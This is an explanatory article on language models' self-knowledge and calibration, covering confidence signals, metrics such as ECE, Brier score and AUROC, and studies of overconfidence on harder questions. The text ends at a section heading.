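# Do language models lose track of what they know where their ability runs out?

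## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. After enough training it can answer questions, write code and solve mathematical problems, but it gets some of them wrong, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to distinguish what it can answer or do correctly from what it cannot. A model has self-knowledge in this sense if it declines the questions it would have got wrong, or gives its answers to them low odds of being correct. This is a test of behaviour, and passing it implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

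Every model also has an edge of ability, the range of tasks over which its success rate falls from high to low. On much easier tasks, nearly every answer is right, so a warning adds little. On much harder tasks, nearly every answer is wrong, and users soon learn to stop asking. At the edge, right and wrong answers are mixed, and a user who cannot check the work needs some signal with each answer to tell them apart.

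Before today's chatbots existed, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers matched how often those answers were right. The answer was "a relatively emphatic no". In one example, T5 had to pick the process that produces oxygen and sugar, and it gave respiration a probability of 1.00, though the correct answer is photosynthesis.

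### Reading a model's confidence

The five common ways to get a confidence estimate from a model differ in what they measure and who can use them.

The oldest is the token probability. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over the answer's $T$ tokens:

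$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Long answers get small products even when they are correct, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which gives an average per token. The result measures how likely a particular wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. In another example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct answer "devoted" got 0.04, while its paraphrase "dedicated" got 0.94. The score also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. A right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one about 57% of the time after a bare question, and 76% of the time after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models' stated confidence in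 the same answers scored 70% on this measure, so which method looked better depended on the context.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Any model that follows instructions can give one, but the numbers are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the items and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right on 85% of those items.

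In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence stated by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is more than its token probability put into words. They took the model's internal state at the line break just after an answer with low stated confidence and inserted it at the same point in a trial where stated confidence was high. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. The state at that line break also accounted for a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. The main experiments suppressed written reasoning, so they concern only the model's immediate assessment of a short answer. In that setting, the stated confidence draws on some evaluation of the answer, even if it expresses that evaluation crudely.

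A third method estimates confidence from agreement among the model's answers, not from what the model reports. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measures the share of samples that reach the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear confident.

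Probes go inside. As a network processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads something off them. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the activations at the last token of a question, before the model had written any answer. They averaged them separately over the questions the model went on to get right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and took the difference as a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$. A new question with activations $h$ then gets the score

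$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint of the two averages. As few as 160 examples gave a robust direction on trivia questions, and the score predicted success there better than the models' own stated confidence. Something similar holds for programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe that read the activations before the first line of code gave a task the model would pass a higher score than one it would fail 88% of the time. Prompt length alone managed 66%.

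The last signal is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It amounts to a confidence score with only two values, separated by a hidden threshold. That threshold depends on the instructions and on training, which often rewards guessing. Even so, abstention seems to share a source with the other signals, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models that volunteered "I don't know" did so mostly on questions with low probe scores.

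Someone using a chatbot sees only text, including stated confidence, hedges and refusals, but can ask a question again and check whether the answers agree. Only developers can get token probabilities, and their access is shrinking. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) surveyed the commercial interfaces and found that Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and 5.4 return them only in some configurations. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove the request for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not offer. Probes require the model's internals, so outsiders can use them only on open models.

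Which signal a user gets matters because the signals do not always agree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. They also checked the public reports on nine recent models, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

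### Measuring it

Whatever the signal, the measures require each of $N$ answers to have a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80%, on 60% of those to which it gives 60%, and so on for every value:

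$$P(y = 1 \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy on a set of tasks, and a negative value means underconfidence:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Since overconfidence at one level of confidence can cancel underconfidence at another, researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

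$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome. Lower is better.

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

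$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages given above for token scores and for the code probe are AUROCs.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. For example, two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get eight right. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 99% to its eight right answers and 90% to its two wrong ones.

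| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 17.2 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.17 or 0.19, depending on the bins |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.162 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, which doesn't help a user find the two mistakes. All sixteen pairings of a right answer with a wrong one are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, and relabelling its confidence levels can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who discards its answers below 95% keeps eight right answers and no wrong ones. The user needs a record of past answers to choose that threshold. The same record makes it easy to correct Model B's numbers, by reading 99% as "right" and 90% as "wrong".

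The Brier scores are almost equal because the measure combines both faults in one number. In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals the squared calibration error, minus the resolution (how much accuracy varies across confidence levels), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. This gives 0 − 0 + 0.160 = 0.160 for Model A and 0.162 − 0.160 + 0.160 = 0.162 for Model B.

Real models show both patterns in milder form. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals with statistically indistinguishable ECEs: 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement between samples and 0.037 for an internal signal. Agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that ECE alone would not show. The comparison is weaker because the pooled figures come from a somewhat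 different set of questions for each signal. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a pattern closer to Model B in open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, which combined strong discrimination with a high ECE.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense favour calibration and consider AUROC less useful in deployment, since it ignores whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They concede, though, that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as Model A does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives more importance to discrimination. Its simulation starts from a well-calibrated signal with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature, and a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Withholding low-confidence answers until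 only 5% of the rest are wrong means discarding 52% of the correct ones. Poor discrimination is the more serious problem for a user at the edge of a model's ability, because knowing that roughly half the answers are wrong does not help the user identify which ones.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Newer models have long since replaced them. Even the largest could seldom solve a school word problem reliably, whereas OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as carrying out multi-step work across code, browsers and professional software. Most of the experiments also used models fresh from pretraining, before the further training that turns a text predictor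 into an assistant. The results are therefore of historical interest, though the questions are still relevant.

The group began with multiple-choice questions. When the options were lettered and the model only had to name a letter, the larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with model size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, the group found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task.

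P(True) extends the idea to open-ended questions. After the model writes an answer, the researcher shows it the question and that answer in a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model gives to "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Twenty examples largely fixed the calibration, and showing the model several of its other attempts also helped on short-answer tasks. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and that advantage grew with model size. The researchers took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. They also suspected that models judge their own answers too leniently, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when presented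 as the user's, but up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise separates confidence in the capability to answer from confidence in one response. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct, using an extra output. P(IK) also changed with the contents of the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers added the relevant Wikipedia article.

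The hardest test was to train P(IK) only on trivia and then apply it to other kinds of tasks. The table shows the largest model's results next to those of a version trained on the first four tasks. Neither version was trained on the school word problems.

| Task | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
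| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On every new task, the version trained only on trivia could distinguish to some degree between questions the model could and couldn't answer. This ability ranged from excellent on arithmetic to slight on story completion, but the probabilities generalized poorly. On arithmetic, this version ranked questions better than it did on trivia, yet had a worse Brier score. It was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Training on the wider mix of tasks improved calibration on the word problems, but the remaining error there shifted to overconfidence.

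Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflects anything about the particular model, or only how hard a question is for everyone. They compared two models of equal size with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them could answer. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore carried a model-specific signal of about six percentage points. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found even less of this signal in newer models. After training, Llama3-70B predicted which questions it would get right with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted which ones Llama would get right with 78.2% accuracy. On a behavioural definition, this still counts as self-knowledge, since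 a warning is useful wherever it comes from. But a general sense of difficulty will mislead on questions where a model's abilities differ from those of other models.

### Three claims

The worry that models lose track of what they know where their ability runs out combines three claims:

1. Overconfidence rises as accuracy falls.
2. Discrimination falls to chance as accuracy falls.
3. Both changes happen exactly at the edge of the model's ability.

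Evidence that a model has become more overconfident is not evidence that it has lost discrimination, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one, on any material. It is overconfident by 4 points on an easy set where it gets 90% right, and by 40 points on a hard set where it gets half right, but its AUROC is 1 on both. A model can also lose discrimination without becoming overconfident. It might separate its right answers from its wrong ones on easy questions, then give 50% to every answer on a hard set and get half of them right. AUROC can also shift with accuracy for statistical reasons, so some researchers prefer metacognitive efficiency, which measures discrimination relative to what performance on the task itself would allow.

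The claim about the edge needs a different kind of evidence because it concerns where a change happens. A researcher needs results for one model at many levels of difficulty, with the success rate at each. Results from two benchmarks can't locate the change. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one and 20% on the other, and on the second its overconfidence is higher and its AUROC lower. The change may have been gradual or sudden, at any level of difficulty between the two, or it may have come from a change of subject and had little to do with difficulty. Averages over several models can't locate the change either, since each model has its edge in a different place.

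A model's estimate of what it knows can also fail on tasks well within its ability. The version of P(IK) trained only on trivia gave uniformly low scores to story-completion questions that the model could often answer, and its AUROC on them was 0.606. Training on story completion raised the AUROC to 0.853. The predictor had failed because it had not been trained on that kind of question, not because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

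## Are models more overconfident on harder questions?

"Overconfidence grows with difficulty" can mean that a single model becomes more overconfident as its questions get harder, or that weak models are more overconfident than strong ones on the same questions. Someone who gives one model increasingly hard work needs to know whether the first is true. Several studies compare models instead, or mix the two comparisons.

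Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) committed to a set of analyses in advance for their preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They found that models were overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists have known about the same pattern in people since the 1970s.

### Eleven models on six question sets

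The models date from 2024 and 2025. Five are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The study classes the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the option with the highest probability counted as its answer.

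Overall, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The table gives the average of the 11 models' results on each question set.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a ready-made answer | 52.1% | 68.9% | 17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10 |
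| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 |

The overall gap of nine points depends on the mix of questions. With the six sets weighted equally, confidence is 80% and accuracy is 73%, a gap of seven points. Models would have looked underconfident in a study of only science trivia and reading comprehension.

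The HaluEval row differs from the others because Michael and colleagues supplied the answers, about half of them false, and asked each model for the probability that each answer was right. Accuracy in this row is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it would be 52% for any model. The 17 points therefore measure how readily models accept a supplied answer, not how they respond to harder questions. The prompt also told each model that the answer was its own, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found inflates confidence.

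The logic puzzles are more informative because no model scored near the average accuracy of 59%. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and the two Gemini models solved 95% to 97% of them, and the other seven models solved 29% to 45%. On the same puzzles, the top four models averaged 94% confidence and 96% accuracy, while the other seven averaged 78% confidence and 37% accuracy. The overconfidence therefore depended on how well a model could solve the puzzles, not on the puzzles alone.

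Some of those models were much less accurate on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, but about as confident or more so. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average confidence was 84% on the reading questions and 81% on the puzzles, though its accuracy fell from 98% to 42%. GPT-4o's confidence rose from 79% to 86%, while its accuracy fell from 93% to 36%. The puzzle set is small, however, because the researchers kept only the 86 of 230 questions to which every model had given a usable response. Logic puzzles also differ from reading questions in many ways besides difficulty.

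### A test in which only the difficulty changes

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to remove that problem. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The subject and format never change, and the difficulty depends mostly on the allowed error, or radius. For example, a guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years of the truth, while a guess about a newborn is very unlikely to be within one.

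The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. Let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The probability that someone who has reached age $a$ survives to age $i$ is

$$S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

and the probability that a guess $k$ falls within $r$ years of the true age at death is

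$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s)$$

The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the value of $p$ for the best possible guess, so it is continuous and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what is hard. The researchers can also compare each stated confidence directly with a true probability. On an ordinary test, they would have to pool many answers to see how often those given with 70% confidence are right.

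The models' confidence changed too little with difficulty, so they were overconfident at the harder 1-year radius and underconfident at the easier 20-year radius. At 1 year they averaged 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%, and at 20 years they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two radii, while stated confidence rose by 46, a little over half as much.

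Overconfidence rose with difficulty much more in some models than in others. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, while Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%. The reasoning models were also better at judging their guesses, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. The guesses themselves were almost equally good. Their average probability of being right was 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, out of a possible 56.8%.

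Memory may explain some of that advantage. The life tables are public, and Claude Sonnet 4, used to judge the models' written working, found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% of those from GPT-o3, and none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Overconfidence still rose with difficulty among responses with no sign of the tables, but those three reasoning models had only 35 to 45 such responses each, and GPT-o3's slope increased from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the advantage, since 692 of its 751 responses showed no sign of the tables and its slope on them was 0.18. Reasoning may not fully explain it either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.19, and several of the other chat models are older or smaller than any in the reasoning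 group.

A deeper objection is that LifeEval tests whether a model can estimate chance, not whether it knows the limits of its own ability. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, and the prompt gives the allowed error. To do well, a model has to work out that its guess is less likely to be right when the allowed error is small. It does not have to notice that it lacks a piece of knowledge or has made a mistake in its reasoning, as it would on an obscure fact or a hard proof. An actuary's spreadsheet would get a perfect score without any self-knowledge. Every model's guesses were also close to the best possible accuracy, so none of the models was at the edge of its ability.

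The objection weakens the good result for reasoning models more than the bad result for chat models. A reasoning model's confidence may track difficulty that the prompt spells out but not difficulty that comes from the model's own ignorance. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, had a shallow slope on LifeEval but 81% confidence on logic puzzles that it mostly got wrong. The objection does less to explain why a chat model would barely adjust its confidence even when the prompt states the difficulty.

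### Humanity's Last Exam, from out of reach to within reach

For difficulty that comes from missing knowledge, the longest public record is Humanity's Last Exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, assembled 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other experts, mostly at graduate level or beyond. Models answer each question and state a confidence from 0% to 100%. The exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, a relative of ECE that squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so gives large gaps more weight:

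$$\text{RMS error} = 100 \times \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

In early 2025, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right with a calibration error of 89, and o1, an early reasoning model, got 8.0% right with an error of 83. The highest accuracy was 13.4%, from o3-mini on the text-only questions, with an error of 80. Phan and colleagues concluded that models fail to recognise when questions exceed their capabilities.

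The way the organisers chose the questions makes that conclusion less certain. They tried each submission on several leading models and kept it only if the models failed. Roughly 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter and went on to human reviewers. This filtering can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. If an examiner discards those 600, the model still has 60% confidence on the remaining 400 but gets all of them wrong. The early calibration errors therefore reflect both real overconfidence and the selection of questions. The selection should matter less for later models, because their mistakes differ from those of the models used in the filter.

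Accuracy then rose quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists recent calibration errors. The most accurate model there gets 54.80% right and has a calibration error of 39, less than half of GPT-4o's. Of two models from the middle of the period, Kimi K2.5 has 24.37% accuracy and an error of 67, and Claude Opus 4.6 has 34.44% accuracy and an error of 46.

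Much of that apparent progress comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its accuracy. If its accuracy rose from 3% to 55%, its error would fall from 97 to 45, even though it had become no better at recognizing its wrong answers. It is more useful to compare each model's error with the error that constant certainty would give. The table sorts the 53 models with a published calibration error by accuracy, and its last column divides the first error by the second.

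| Accuracy | Models | Median calibration error | Median share of the error from constant certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 81 | 87% |
| 10% to 40% | 25 | 57 | 74% |
| Above 40% | 6 | 44.5 | 85% |

Calibration error nearly halved from the bottom group to the top one, but it hardly changed relative to the error a model would have if it were always certain. For most models, the error shrank because more of their confident answers were right, not because they had become better at doubting the wrong ones. Users still benefit, since a confident answer is now more likely to be right. Better calibration is also possible at this level of accuracy, since two models on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% but calibration errors of 20 and 51.

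Wrong answer keys account for another part of the error. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly with 95% confidence looks both mistaken and overconfident. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had subject experts check all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The table shows results on the text-only questions for three of the models they tested, first on those where they changed the problem or the answer, and then on the full set.

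| Model | Changed questions: before | Changed questions: after | Full set: before | Full set: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0% right, error 74 | 48.9% right, error 45 | 40.4% right, error 56 | 48.2% right, error 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% right, error 63 | 52.5% right, error 28 | 33.4% right, error 45 | 43.3% right, error 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% right, error 59 | 50.2% right, error 27 | 39.0% right, error 40 | 46.8% right, error 32 |

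On the full set, the repairs lowered calibration error by 7 to 10 points for each of the seven models in the published results. This may overstate the effect of faulty answer keys. The team chose which questions to examine partly by looking for strong disagreement between models' answers and the official one, and models also proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but focusing on questions where models disagree with the key will tend to produce corrections that favour the models.

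Even after the repairs, the models were considerably overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro's error on the full set was 49, barely below the 52 it would have been if the model were always certain. The models were a little less confident when a question was faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired the faulty problem statements, average confidence rose in every model, by 2 to 11 points.

The exam's history mostly compares different models on the same questions, not one model on easier and harder ones.

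### Do weak models overrate themselves most?

In psychology, the Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their performance. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, compared four models on 1,500 questions from each of four standard tests and reported a similar effect.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
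|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 |

The effect depends almost entirely on Kimi K2. Among the other three models, the most accurate is not the least overconfident. Kimi K2 scored only 6.6% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four endings for a short passage. Random guessing would score about 25% on the 1,500 questions, so a score this low suggests that the marking program misread Kimi K2's answers. The same problem may explain its 3.9% on open-ended trivia. If many of the answers marked wrong were right, much of Kimi K2's apparent overconfidence comes from marking errors.

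At least two of the standard deviations reported for confidence are also too large to be possible on a scale from 0 to 100. Numbers on that scale with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, reached when every number is either 0 or 100. For Claude Haiku 4.5, with a mean of 86.0, the maximum is 34.7, but the paper reports 41.0. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mean of 99.5, the maximum is 7.1, but the paper reports 16.1. Either some recorded values lay outside the scale or the calculation went wrong. Ghosh and Panday nevertheless cite the 41.0 as evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question.

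The comparison between tests is more plausible. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose standard deviation is at least possible, averaged 99.5% confidence on both school science and open-ended trivia, but its accuracy was 88.3% on science and 57.2% on trivia. Strict marking of free-text trivia answers may exaggerate the difference in accuracy. GPT-4o also failed to lower its confidence on logic puzzles.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It examined separately whether weaker models overestimate themselves more and whether each model overestimates itself more in the languages it knows least. Its plots suggest that both are true. The small models Mistral and Phi-3 greatly overestimated their performance, and overconfidence was higher for rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than for Python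 or JavaScript.

The statistics in the paper do not support this reading. In its main correlations, "overestimation" means the difference between two kinds of confidence, the probability that a model states and a score from asking which of two questions it is more confident about, rather than confidence minus accuracy. This difference grows with performance, with a correlation of 0.775, so treating it as ordinary overconfidence would imply that overconfidence increases with performance. The paper also prints the same correlations and significance levels for models as for languages. Six models could not produce a significance level that extreme, so the rows for models appear to be copied from those for languages. The remaining evidence is the plots of stated confidence against accuracy. They are consistent with the findings of Michael and colleagues on the comparison between questions, but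 their evidence on models comes from only six models.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 15 models each answered a private set of 200 four-option questions three times. Accuracy ranged from 55.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and ECE in the published results. But GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had very different ECEs (0.083 and 0.198) even though both got about 70% right. Part of GPT-5 Nano's advantage comes from the scoring, which counted a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. The 15 models are also not independent, since three of them are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. Those three had ECEs between 0.067 and 0.078, so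 extra reasoning changed calibration very little within one model. This is a further reason to doubt that reasoning alone explains the wide gap on LifeEval.

The differences between questions in ConfidenceBench go against a simple hard-easy effect. A quarter of the questions ask about things that only someone in a particular place at a particular time could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. These should be the hardest questions in the set, yet the strong models were underconfident on them. They usually gave 25%, the figure that the prompt recommended for a random guess, and were right more often than that. To give 25%, a model only has to recognise from the wording that it is guessing. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated of the 15 models, was slightly underconfident on these questions. It was severely overconfident on puzzles about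 moving objects and on recalling exact words from well-known books, where a plausible answer can easily be mistaken for a known one.

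## How much of that pattern is statistics?

A model that knew its exact chance of success on every question could still look overconfident on the hard ones. This can happen through luck in a short test or because of how a researcher decides which questions count as hard. Other parts of the pattern also have a statistical explanation but would still mislead a user.

### Two ways to look overconfident

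Suppose that Model C has a 90% chance of success on each of 500 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 500, and that it states exactly those figures. It will get about 450 of the easier questions right and 150 of the harder ones. That leaves 50 mistakes at 90% confidence and 350 at 30%, so its average confidence is

$$\text{wrong answers: } \frac{50 \times 0.9 + 350 \times 0.3}{400} = 37.5\% \qquad \text{right answers: } \frac{450 \times 0.9 + 150 \times 0.3}{600} = 75\%$$

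A researcher who examined only the mistakes would find 37.5% confidence and 0% accuracy, and might conclude that the model is overconfident wherever it fails. Examining only the correct answers would make the same model look underconfident by 25 points. Both gaps come from sorting the answers by outcome, which the model couldn't know in advance. If a calibrated model gives each question a confidence $p$, its average confidence on wrong answers is $E[p(1-p)]/E[1-p]$, which is above zero unless every $p$ is 0 or 1. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) argues that even people whose opinions are always rational will look overconfident on the questions they got wrong.

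Model D has the same chances of being right on the same 1,000 questions, but it gives 60% confidence for all of them. It gets about 600 right, so it is also calibrated overall.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence on all questions | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence on the harder half | 0 | 30 points |
| Overconfidence on the easier half | 0 | −30 points |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 37.5% | 60% |
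| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Model D has a real gap in self-knowledge that Model C lacks. The harder questions were harder before either model answered, so Model D could have given them lower confidence, as Model C did. A user who asks Model D only harder questions gets answers at 60% confidence that are right 30% of the time, while Model C gives the same user lower confidence that matches its accuracy.

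Such a gap need not come from a reasoning error. In one of Dorst's examples, someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, it is rational to be 60% confident that any given toss will land heads, even though the ten tosses will land either all heads or all tails. Model D's confidence may likewise be rational given poor information about its own abilities. The model still lacks self-knowledge in the behavioural sense, because its confidence doesn't separate what it can do from what it can't.

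To tell these cases apart, a study has to define difficulty by something other than the answers it is judging, such as the number of steps in a problem or the model's success rate on earlier attempts. Defining hard questions as the ones the model got wrong doesn't meet this requirement. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that several leading models had failed, which meets it only partly because models often make the same mistakes.

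### What psychologists learned from people

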